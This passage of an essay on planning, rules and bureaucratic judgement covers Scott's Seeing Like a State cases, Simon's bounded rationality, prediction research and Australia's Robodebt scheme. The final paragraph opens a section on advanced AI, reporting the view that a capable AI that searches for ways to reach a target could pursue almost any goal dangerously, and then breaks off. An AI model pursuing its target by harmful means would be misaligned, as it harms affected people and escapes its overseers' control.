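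Villagers objected to losing grazing and firewood, but the law treated it as theft to take much of what they had always taken. The historian Peter Linebaugh reports that about 150,000 of some 207,000 prosecutions in Prussia in 1836 were for stealing wood and similar forest offences.

The decline in yields was real but less general than Scott's account suggests. Julian Evans, a British forester, reviewed the evidence in *Sustainability of Forest Plantations* (1999). A 1923 survey of lower-lying Saxon forests found a severe drop in 8 per cent of later plantings, and Evans attributes most of it to spruce on unsuitable sites. By the 1990s, young spruce in Saxony grew faster than comparable trees had 50 or 100 years earlier, perhaps because air pollution had added nitrogen to the soil. Cotta's warning about insects has held up better. Between 2018 and early 2021, drought, storms and bark beetles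 destroyed about 500,000 hectares of German forest, most of it spruce.

### Moving Tanzania into villages

Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, wanted farmers to leave their scattered homesteads and live in villages. There the government could give them schools, clinics and clean water, and they could farm partly in common. In 1967 he wrote that such villages had to be voluntary. By 1973 only about 2 million people, roughly one in seven, lived in them. In November of that year he ordered people to move into villages by the end of 1976.

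Officials chose many sites from maps and favoured places beside roads, where lorries and inspectors could reach them. A 1975 law set a minimum of 250 households per village. By about 1976 the government counted some 13 million villagers. Many had stayed where they were, and officials had declared their existing settlements villages, but Scott estimates that at least 5 million people moved.

Many did not go willingly. Militiamen loaded families' belongings onto lorries, then burned or unroofed the houses so nobody could go back. Juma Mwapachu, an official in the Shinyanga region, defended the compulsion in 1976, writing that the state had to act as a father and make sure its people chose a better life.

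The state's purchases of maize fell from about 106,000 tonnes in 1972/73 to about 24,000 in 1974/75, when Tanzania had to import around 300,000 tonnes. The political scientist Michael Lofchie blamed villagisation in a 1978 article, but the move coincided with a severe drought. Low official prices also encouraged farmers to sell privately, so purchases are a poor guide to the size of the harvest. By 1977/78 the state was buying more than 200,000 tonnes, although most people still lived in the new villages. The upheaval of moving therefore probably did more immediate damage than village life. The villages also had benefits. Primary school enrolment rose from about 1.2 million in 1974 to more than 3 million in 1980.

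The government had good reasons to expect trouble. Between 1947 and 1951, Britain had tried to grow groundnuts on a vast scale in the same country, using tractors but knowing very little about the soil, and had written off £36 million. In 1966, Nyerere's own government had abandoned a set of expensive planned settlements.

Tanzania also had villages that worked. In the Ruvuma region, farmers had formed more than a dozen communal villages by choice, run by an association that set its own rules. Regional officials resented its independence, and in 1969 the governing party dissolved it. No other party could legally take up the association's case. Officials' careers depended on how many people they moved, so few of them had reason to report that a site lacked water. Farmers resisted with the methods Scott had seen in Malaysia, and many gradually returned home over the following years, but this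 was too slow to stop a campaign that lasted only three years.

Alexander's reading of the book only partly fits this case. Tanzanian officials did care about straight rows of houses, which fits his description of high modernism as "an aesthetic taste masquerading as a scientific philosophy". But he also writes that such schemes usually succeeded for the state while failing the people, and Tanzania's government did not gain much control over its farmers. It had to import food because they wouldn't sell to it.

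### What the plans left out

Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the knowledge that planners ignored. He defined it as knowledge that comes only from "long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks", a phrase the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in *High Modernism made our world*, a Programmable Mutter essay written just after Scott's death in 2024. Scott contrasted metis with *techne*, and the two terms correspond closely to Oakeshott's practical and technical knowledge.

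Scott's favourite example came from his Malaysian village, where red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An old man named Mat Isa knew that small black ants elsewhere in his yard were enemies of the red ants and laid their eggs in the dried, curled leaves of a certain palm. He set out the leaves, waited for the black ants to lay their eggs, and leaned the leaves against the tree when the eggs were about to hatch. The black ants drove the red ones away. A manual could now include this trick, but its author would have to learn it from someone like Mat Isa, who had watched the insects for years.

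An experienced German forester would have known which slopes suited beech better, and that spruce has shallow roots and blows over on wet ground. Evans describes spruce planted in the wrong places, which is what we would expect when a general table replaces that knowledge. In much of Tanzania, farmers planted several crops together, spread their plots across different soils so that one bad season wouldn't destroy everything, and left each field fallow for years to recover.

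Settling 250 households in one place makes fallowing harder, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a family crops 2 hectares a year and rests each field for four years after one year of use. It then needs 10 hectares, and if it lives in the middle of them, no field is more than about 200 metres away. A village of 250 such families needs 2,500 hectares, or 25 square kilometres. Even if this land forms a perfect circle around the houses, the farthest fields are almost 3 kilometres away. Families can walk there every day and carry the harvest back, or they can use the nearer fields more often and exhaust the soil. Scott reports that about 60 per cent of the new villages were on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation.

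Farrell thinks Scott was much better at criticism than at proposing an alternative. He points out that hardly anyone, including most peasants, wants to return to a society based on peasant knowledge. He leaves open whether language models, which simplify text without reducing it to rules, will ease the problem Scott described or make it worse.

### Markets, and the quarrel over Hayek

Scott wrote that large-scale capitalism, like the state, imposes grids and uniformity, with the difference that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". In 1928 three Americans spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a Soviet wheat farm of some 500,000 acres on land they had never seen. They used methods that large American growers admired.

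William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), a history of Chicago that Scott liked, describes how a market created a simplified system on its own. In the 1850s the Chicago Board of Trade sorted wheat into a few grades. Warehouses could then combine grain from many farmers in one bin, and a buyer in New York could order a grade without seeing it. Trade grew enormously, but warehouse owners also learned to mix good wheat with bad until the bin barely met its grade.

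The economist Brad DeLong admires *Seeing Like a State* but accuses Scott of restating Hayek without admitting it. His review essay *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) places the book at the end of the Austrian economists' long struggle against central planning. His *On James Scott and Friedrich Hayek* (2007) lists what the two men share, including the belief that people on the spot have practical knowledge and must have room to use it. Timothy B. Lee also puts Scott in Hayek's tradition in Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010), but notes that Scott did not accept Hayek's policies.

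Scott wrote in his introduction that his case against a certain kind of state was not a case for the unregulated markets that Hayek and Milton Friedman wanted. In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, Farrell (2007) replies to DeLong that Scott's disagreement with Hayek is real and partly convincing, but that Scott should have developed it further.

Hayek and Scott differ mainly over prices. Hayek thought they let people act on dispersed knowledge, while Scott thought a price, like a tax register, leaves out most of what matters locally. Both can be right, since a farmer may learn from a price that wheat is scarce but not that his neighbour's well is running dry. On disasters, though, Scott's own conditions favour DeLong. A shopper who dislikes the hard tomatoes that growers have bred for machines can often buy others, but a farmer whom the militia is loading onto a lorry has no such choice. Companies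 come close to that power mainly where they control the only jobs or land, often with a government's help.

### Choosing cases that failed

Scott chose cases because they had failed, which limits what he can prove from them. Suppose governments launch 100 sweeping schemes and 20 end in disaster. A historian who studies only those 20 may find all four conditions in every one, but he won't know whether the other 80 also had them. Scott's subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, accurately refers only to certain schemes. Some readers have been less careful. Alexander, for example, lists big American farming companies among modern schemes that yielded less per acre than traditional methods. But American farmers harvested about 25 bushels of maize per acre in the early 1930s and now harvest more than 170.

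Standard measures are another success. The local measures they replaced largely reflected who had power over whom, and their variety hurt the weak. Scott himself gives the examples, which Slate Star Codex quotes. A pint held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Lords could lend grain in small baskets and demand repayment in large ones, and between 1674 and 1716 the bushel they used to collect the main feudal rent grew by about a third. Peasants complained about changing measures on the eve of the French Revolution, and the revolutionaries presented the metre as something the people had long wanted.

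Smallpox vaccination is harder for Scott to explain. Health workers used one vaccine and one simple needle across dozens of countries, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. They did rely on local knowledge. In eastern Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone, so he asked missionaries with radios where the outbreaks were and vaccinated people near them. But the historian Paul Greenough has documented how vaccinators in South Asia in the 1970s sometimes broke into houses at night and held people down. The campaign succeeded even though it combined a standard plan, great confidence, coercion and villagers who could do little about it.

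This is probably because human bodies respond to smallpox vaccine in much the same way everywhere, whereas fields differ in soil and rain. A plan can safely leave out local differences that have little effect on the result. The planners Scott describes often didn't know which differences those were and hadn't tried to find out.

### German towns under French law

The most direct statistical test of sweeping reform by force comes from Germany. Between 1792 and 1815 French armies controlled parts of the country, where they abolished the guilds and feudal privileges and introduced equality before the law. Hayek had argued that institutions have to evolve and can't be designed. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues asked in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011) whether the occupied territories did worse afterwards.

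The economists divided Germany into 19 territories. The French ruled two for 19 years, five for 6 years and one for 3 years, and did not rule the other eleven. Good income figures don't exist, so the economists used urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the Elbe, that share rose from 11.8 to 43.6 per cent between 1800 and 1900 in the occupied territories, and from 8.5 to 35.6 per cent in the others.

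The occupied territories already had more townspeople in 1800, so a comparison of totals would be unfair. The economists instead estimated

urbanisation = a constant for each territory + a constant for each year + α × years of French rule,

with a separate α for each date. The first constant absorbs whatever was permanently different about a territory, and the second whatever happened across Germany at that date. The estimates of α for 1900 are as follows.

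| Territories | Weighted by population? | α for 1900 | Standard error | Joint p-value, 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 west of the Elbe | Yes | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 13 west of the Elbe | No | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| All 19 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| All 19 | No | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The first estimate implies that 19 years of French rule added 19 × 0.63, or about 12 percentage points, to urbanisation by 1900. But the standard errors are large, and none of the four estimates is clearly different from zero. The p-values come from joint tests of the three later dates, and only those for the weighted estimates suggest an effect beyond chance. There was no gain by 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues think the reforms mattered only once industry arrived and new firms could take advantage of them.

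They then measured reform directly by averaging the number of years that four reforms had been in force in each territory. They used the length of French rule to isolate the part of this average that came from the occupation. Each additional year of reform was associated with 0.29 points more urbanisation (standard error 0.10). By 1900 the Rhineland had about 46 more years of reform than the average unoccupied territory in the west, which implies a difference in urbanisation of about 13 points.

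In *The French revolution and German industrialization*, Kopsidis and Bromley (2016) corrected 31 of the 57 reform dates and dropped the abolition of serfdom from the reforms counted, because they say serfdom had effectively ended before the French came. These changes reduce the occupied territories' average lead over the unoccupied ones in the west, as of 1850, from about 16 years of reform to about 4. They also attribute the growth of towns to coal rather than reform. Acemoglu and colleagues had already run their analysis without the Ruhr coalfield and found an estimate of 0.55, but it was even less certain.

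Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work*, used finer data on several hundred Prussian counties, including teachers' incomes and tax revenue, to re-examine a later study of the same reforms. The French had mostly occupied western Prussia, which was already richer than the east. After controlling for regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule. In the original study, controlling for how far east a territory lay had made the estimate larger, but that study covered only 13 territories, too few to separate many possible causes.

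Neither the original economists nor their critics found lasting economic damage from the French reforms, which counts against the belief that radical reform by an invading army must cause it. This evidence doesn't establish that the French made German towns grow. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the occupation caused great suffering, which urbanisation figures don't measure.

This weakens Hayek's claim more than Scott's, because the French reform removed restrictions. In Aachen and Cologne the guilds had delayed new spinning machines. After the French abolished the guilds, a weaver could buy a machine or keep his old loom, and officials in Paris did not need to know which was better. The Tanzanian government, by contrast, told farmers where to live, and often what to plant and how. A uniform law that removes restrictions leaves people free to use what they know, so it needs much less local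 knowledge to succeed than a plan that prescribes how they must work.

### What remains of the thesis

Scott's four conditions explain why a bad plan can continue for so long better than they predict whether a plan will fail. The smallpox campaign met most of them in places and succeeded. The French reforms also met several, and no one has found that they did lasting economic harm.

India provides a rough test. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties, jailed its opponents and censored the press. It also pressed officials to meet sterilisation quotas, and many withheld pay, licences or housing from people who refused. Doctors performed about 8 million sterilisations in 1976–77, roughly three times as many as the year before. Gandhi then called an election and lost it in March 1977, partly because of this campaign. In 1977–78 the number of sterilisations fell below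 1 million. India still had the same census, the same clinics and many of the same officials, but people could now vote against the government and read about what it had done.

This supports the view that the danger lies in institutional form. In Tanzania, too, a cleverer district officer could have chosen better sites, but he would have had no authority to let people stay where they were. If farmers had been free to refuse, as Nyerere's own 1967 policy allowed, most of the harm would not have happened. How much freedom officials should have is a separate question, which experiments have studied.

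Scott also gives some support to those who blame too little reasoning, because high modernism is partly a mistake about evidence. A more careful planner would have tried a few villages, watched several harvests and asked the farmers who left why they had gone. But the party already had evidence of this kind from the Ruvuma villages, and it dissolved the association that ran them.

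## The defence of rules and calculation, tested against cases

A defender of formal procedure would say that Tanzania's government needed more of it. If farmers could have gone to court to enforce Nyerere's promise of voluntary villages, many of the lorries that moved them might never have left. On this view, people blame rules and calculation for harm that comes from too little reasoning, poor information or abuse of power. The defender would also argue that people with limited minds can solve large problems together only by following procedures.

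### Simon and the limits of one mind

The American political scientist Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, did most to develop this argument. He met the problem as a student in 1935, while studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly, and they disagreed about how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and paying people to supervise play. According to textbook economics, they should have divided it so that an extra dollar would do as much good in one use as in the other. Simon found that nobody did this or knew how to, because a mended fence and an hour of supervised play have no common measure.

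The ideal decision-maker of economic theory knows all her options, foresees what each would lead to and picks the best. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and later work, Simon described real people as thinking of a few options, foreseeing some of the consequences and running out of time. He called this bounded rationality. He meant that people have reasons for what they do but limited knowledge, attention and ability to calculate, not that they are irrational.

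A person in this position can satisfice, Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. She sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. She raises the standard if good options turn up easily and lowers it if none appears.

A constructed example shows why this can be better than looking for the best. A council has 50 tenders for a building contract. Their quality ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and assessing each one takes staff time worth 2 points.

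| How the officer chooses | Tenders assessed, on average | Average quality of the winner | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first above 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78 |
| Takes the first above 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Takes the first above 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| Assesses all 50 and takes the best | 50 | 98 | −2 |

The officer who insists on the best tender gets a slightly better builder, but the search for him uses up everything she gained. The table also shows that satisficing can work well without the ideal standard. The ideal is 80, but an officer who can't work that out and guesses 70 loses only about 2 points.

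Satisficing also helps when goals have no common measure. Milwaukee could have required that every playground be safe and have a supervisor on summer afternoons, then accepted any budget that achieved both. Nobody would have had to decide how many fences an hour of play is worth. But someone would still have had to set the two standards, and as the eight-minute ambulance target showed, a threshold gives people little reason to do better than it requires.

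### How institutions divide a problem

Simon thought that organisations exist largely because of these limits. In his example, a city wants to reduce its losses from fire, which is far too large a problem for one person, so its fire department divides the work into preventing fires and putting them out. Those responsible for putting them out decide where to build stations, and a captain at one station decides how to get his crew to a burning house. Each person takes a goal from the level above and reasons only about how to achieve it. The captain doesn't consider whether the city should spend the money on schools instead, and he shouldn't when he is on his way to a fire.

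Horkheimer deplored this habit of reasoning only about the means to a purpose that somebody else has fixed, but Simon thought it allowed thousands of people to reason about one problem. If every official reopened every question, the department would lose the benefit of dividing the work.

Simon also recognized a drawback of dividing work among specialists. He and DeWitt Dearborn gave 23 business executives the same long description of a steel company and asked each to name its most important problem. Five of the six who worked in sales named sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. The study is tiny, but it suggests that people who work on one part of a problem come to see it as the main part, even when asked to consider the whole.

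Procedure also helps when people disagree about ends. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that people can often agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. American liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while some conservatives hoped it would lead unions to demand less from private pension schemes. Habermas would find this kind of agreement shallow, but it was enough to get pensioners paid, and Congress might never have passed anything if it had tried to settle its ultimate values first.

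### Protection from the official

Du Gay answered Bauman with a moral defence of rules, arguing that an official who must treat everyone alike can't easily favour his friends, sell his decisions or act on his prejudices.

Voter registration in Mississippi shows what an official can do without such a rule. In the 1950s state law required anyone registering to vote to interpret a section of the state constitution to the county registrar's satisfaction. The registrar chose which of the 285 sections to use, so he could give a white applicant the sentence that forbids imprisonment for debt and a black applicant a long passage about taxation. In 1965 Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended these tests and let federal examiners register people who met plain requirements such as age and residence. Within two years, the share of black adults in Mississippi who were registered rose from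 about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent. The new rule wasn't the only cause, because civil rights workers had campaigned for registration for years. But under the old law, registrars had turned most of their applicants away.

This argument depends on what the rule requires. The 1941 German decree that confiscated the property of deported Jews left tax officials very little discretion, and this limit protected nobody.

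### Formulas against experts

The best evidence for calculation comes from psychology. Suppose a parole board knows a prisoner's age, record and conduct in prison, and wants to predict whether he will commit another crime. Its members can read the file, discuss it and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the same facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Psychologists call the first method clinical prediction and the second mechanical prediction.

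Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with mechanical predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. More experienced experts did not close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from a clinical interview, which many of them consider their best source.

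An average advantage of 10 per cent is modest, and in about half the studies experts did at least as well as the formula. But a formula usually costs much less, which is a reason to use it when the two are equally accurate. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. They also make clear that they are comparing only ways of combining information. The formula may include an interviewer's rating, so a mechanical method can still depend on human observation.

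A simple formula can beat someone who knows far more, partly because it is consistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell, from the test scores of 861 patients, which were psychotic and which neurotic. For each clinician he fitted a formula that imitated that clinician's judgements, without using any information about the patients' actual diagnoses. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no information the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's own policy in the same way every time, while the clinicians got tired or gave too much weight to an odd score.

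These studies support the view that harm often comes from poor reasoning, and that a rule can improve that reasoning. They don't test everything that happens when an institution adopts a formula. Researchers need an outcome they can record, such as an arrest or a diagnosis, which may be only a proxy for what the institution wants. In most of these studies, the people being judged also had no reason to change their behaviour to suit the formula, whereas bankers and ambulance managers changed theirs once a measure began to matter to them.

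### Civil servants and economic growth

Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested Weber's claim about the technical superiority of bureaucracy. They asked experts on 35 developing countries how the main economic agencies in each had recruited and promoted their staff between 1970 and 1990, and combined the answers into a "Weberianness Scale". A country scored highly if its officials had to pass an examination or hold a relevant degree, and could then expect a long and rewarding career. Countries with higher scores grew faster, even when Evans and Rauch allowed for how rich and well educated each country had been at the start.

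In a companion paper, *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, Rauch and Evans (1999) asked which features mattered most. They compared the same countries' scores with the ratings for corruption and red tape that private agencies sell to investors. Recruitment on merit predicted better ratings from two of the three agencies they used. They could not clearly establish that good salaries or secure careers made a difference. Another paper, *Bureaucratic Effects*, found a strong relationship between the scores and lower poverty in 29 countries, but it isn't an independent check because it used the same scores.

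The relationship with growth has not held up well. A comparison of 35 countries can't rule out that something else, such as a long history of stable government, produced both good officials and growth. Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell, in a later article also called *Bureaucracy and Growth*, used measures that go back to 1789 for some countries, so they could test whether a country grew faster after its own bureaucracy improved. They concluded that the earlier comparisons had vastly overstated the relationship. A summary from Lund University, where Teorell works, says that if there is an effect, it may be short-term and stronger in recent decades.

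Weber's defenders can't confidently claim that merit recruitment makes countries rich. The evidence that it is associated with less corruption is a little better, but it relies on investors' ratings. These are opinions, and an agency may rate a country's officials highly because its economy is doing well.

### Discretion for purchasing officers in Pakistan

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports an experiment that, unlike these studies, gave some officials more freedom than others and compared the results. The researchers worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and about 600 officers in 26 districts who bought supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. Before an officer could pay a supplier, a monitor in the government's accounting office had to approve the purchase and could ask for more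 documents. This check was meant to prevent officers from stealing or overpaying friends.

The economists randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first group got more autonomy, through a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand and petty cash they could spend without prior approval. The second could earn a bonus for getting good value. The third got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

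Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9 per cent, for goods of the same quality. The reduction was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus had little effect overall, but it worked where the monitor approved purchases promptly. This makes sense, since an officer can do little to earn a bonus while his purchases are waiting for someone else's approval.

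In the districts with slow monitors, a rule against corruption cost the public more than it saved, so more checking doesn't always reduce waste. But the experiment doesn't favour discretion everywhere, because it concerned cheap, standard goods whose prices are easy to compare. An officer who buys a power station has more opportunity to steal. The fixed list of documents was also a rule, and it gave the officer more freedom by limiting the discretion of monitors, who had been using it badly.

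### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government used a mechanical procedure to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who often didn't owe it. At first this looks like the critics' best case. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, examined it in detail, and the Tasmanian Times reprinted the overview of the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

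Australian law bases most working-age benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, which claimants report to the Department of Human Services. Employers tell the tax office what they paid each person over a period that may be as long as a year. For some years the department had compared the two sets of figures. When they didn't match, an officer might open the file, speak to the claimant and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely.

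Under Robodebt the department planned to pursue 866,857 potential overpayments from three past tax years, with as little work by its own staff as possible. A letter told the person to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't answer, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided the total equally among the fortnights and treated the result as her income for each one.

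A hypothetical case shows how averaging income could go wrong. A woman earns A$1,600 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports A$20,800 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$800 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing.

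To see the size of the debt, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) She was entitled to the full A$500. With an income of A$800, she would have been entitled to only

500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$150.

The software therefore calculates that the department overpaid her by A$350 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$4,550 in all. The scheme commonly added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the claimed debt to A$5,005, although she owes nothing.

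If she had earned A$800 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. But The Conversation's *Why robodebts use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official figures for 2014 showing that nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week, and about 53 per cent had pay that varied between pay periods. People also tend to claim benefits because their income has fallen. The department was therefore applying a method that works for steady earners to a group with unusually few of them.

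The department could have learned this from the people concerned, but the scheme made it hard for them to answer. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but it now asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people use the website. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The department never properly evaluated those trials, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

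### The warnings, and why they failed

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers about the proposal. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that in November 2014 they advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation. SBS reported that a former director at the department told the Royal Commission the advice was "black and white".

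In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the legislation. By 3 March they had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the measure as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

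Staff objected too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director at Human Services complained in 2014 that the department was putting the policy forward without testing. Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told the Royal Commission about the flaws she had seen before she left in July 2017, and The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded. Other employees wrote to the Commission anonymously because they feared the consequences. In submissions reported by Johnson (2023), they said that both frontline staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal.

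A government taskforce later examined why such warnings had so little effect, and InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) summarises its findings. No single person was accountable for the scheme, senior leaders were intimidating, and staff felt unable to raise risks. Managers often treated criticism as an attempt to delay government policy. Some gave junior staff unmanageable workloads, then cited those workloads to explain why nobody had paid attention to the legal risk.

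Outside bodies did no better. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, after many newspaper reports of false debts and one suicide. The Department of Social Services first sent him a new opinion in which one of its lawyers supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers quoted him for the next two years.

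Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, because its members held that an average can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department's own principles required it to refer such decisions for a possible appeal if it disagreed with them, but it corrected the individual cases and kept averaging for everyone else. This was easy because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for the final version.

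Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling. But at its lawyers' suggestion it also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, who advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case in November and conceded this.

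In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. SBS reports that a taskforce found that two former heads of the Department of Human Services and ten other officials had breached the public service code of conduct. The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. A general manager at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and an official at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly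 because the law does not allow prosecutors to use what the officials admitted to it.

### Robodebt and the three questions

Robodebt looks mostly like ordinary error followed by ordinary wrongdoing, rather than harm that occurred although each person reasoned well about his own part. It was a mistake to infer fortnightly income from a yearly total, and lawyers had said so at the start. An official who left averaging out of the Cabinet paper may have reasoned well about how to get it approved, but he did it by deceiving his colleagues, and nobody who defends formal procedure has to defend that.

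Whether a better reasoner would have prevented it depends on the post they held. Taylor understood the problem but could not stop the scheme, whereas the head of either department probably could have. This judgement doesn't rely on hindsight, since the 2014 advice was in the files, ministers had been told of it in the February minute, and by January 2017 the results were in the newspapers. The Royal Commission considers that the government should have abandoned the scheme or drastically changed it that month. It also held ministers responsible. There was very little welfare fraud, but politicians of both main parties had long talked as if it were common, and officials were eager to find the savings that ministers wanted.

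Other rules would also have helped, even with the same people. The strongest evidence is the department's own earlier practice. It had used the same tax data for years, and as long as a mismatch only prompted an officer to look at the file, averaging did not produce false debts on anything like this scale. The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also mostly concern institutional form. For example, departments would have to give Cabinet ministers any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation when they submit the proposal, and record in writing why they have left a legal opinion in draft. The tribunal's successor would have to publish its important decisions.

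Defenders of procedure can point out that Robodebt broke the rules throughout. Parliament had told officials to use actual fortnightly income. In Weber's terms, the scheme had the calculation that formal rationality requires but not the general rules, because officials did not follow the law they were supposed to apply. A court, itself a highly formal institution, finally stopped it. Critics can answer that the department had lawyers, an ombudsman, a tribunal and a code of conduct throughout, and that these failed for four years because each relied on officials to tell the truth. Both points seem right to me, but the second limits what new rules can achieve, because a manager who hid legal advice from Cabinet might also have found a way around a duty to attach it.

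### When rules do better than judgement

The studies of prediction and the history of Robodebt both concern a formula that replaced an official. They seem to contradict each other, but they differ in what people did before trusting the formula.

A parole formula is based on many earlier cases that resemble the new one and whose outcomes are known. The facts that predicted reoffending last year will probably predict it next year, and if that changes, someone who keeps checking predictions against results will notice. A rule will usually do at least as well as an expert, and will treat similar people alike, when cases repeat, the same facts keep predicting the same outcomes, and people get feedback. Robodebt's income averaging met only the first of these conditions. It was applied to hundreds of thousands of cases, but nobody took a sample, obtained the payslips and compared people's actual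 fortnightly incomes with the calculated ones. A few hundred files would have been enough to show the problem.

Rules do worse with unusual cases. Paul Meehl, who wrote the 1996 review with Grove, gave the standard example in 1954. A formula correctly predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People see such exceptions too often, however. Overriding a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases a person picks out. If the formula is right 80 per cent of the time and someone picks cases on a vague feeling, they will change about four correct predictions to wrong ones for every error they correct.

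In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired after the test came in stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers could still choose an applicant with a worse score, and the more often a manager did this, the sooner their workers tended to leave. Employers care about more than how long workers stay, but the workers hired by managers who overrode the test don't seem to have been more productive.

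That is a reason to limit overrides rather than forbid them, and to give people another way to correct a mistake. Appeals are a practical way to do this, because the person with the broken leg knows about it and has a strong reason to speak up. Successful appeals can also show an institution where its rule goes wrong, provided that someone collects them and looks for a pattern. The department had such a record in the tribunal's decisions but chose to treat each defeat as an isolated case.

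An appeal helps much less when the person appealing must also prove the institution wrong. The department had legal power to ask employers for exact dates and payments, and its officers had routinely used it. Under the scheme, a former café worker with no payslips had to get these records herself, from an employer she might have left on bad terms or one that had since closed. Putting the burden of proof on her made the department's results depend on who could answer a letter. In the 2015 trials, about 60% of people did not respond, and the scheme's rules counted their silence against them whether they owed money, had moved house or had never opened the envelope.

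## Does the danger of advanced AI lie in its reasoning or in the goals imposed on it?

The software behind Robodebt could do little more than divide a yearly income by 26. Officials had always looked for the ways to raise debts, so the program did not search for another method when the government conceded in court that this one was unlawful. Companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search on their own for ways to reach a target. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a capable enough system of this kind would be dangerous with almost any target. Others think the danger still comes from the target and whoever imposed it, as it would in a badly designed ministry.

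### Why almost any goal might be dangerous

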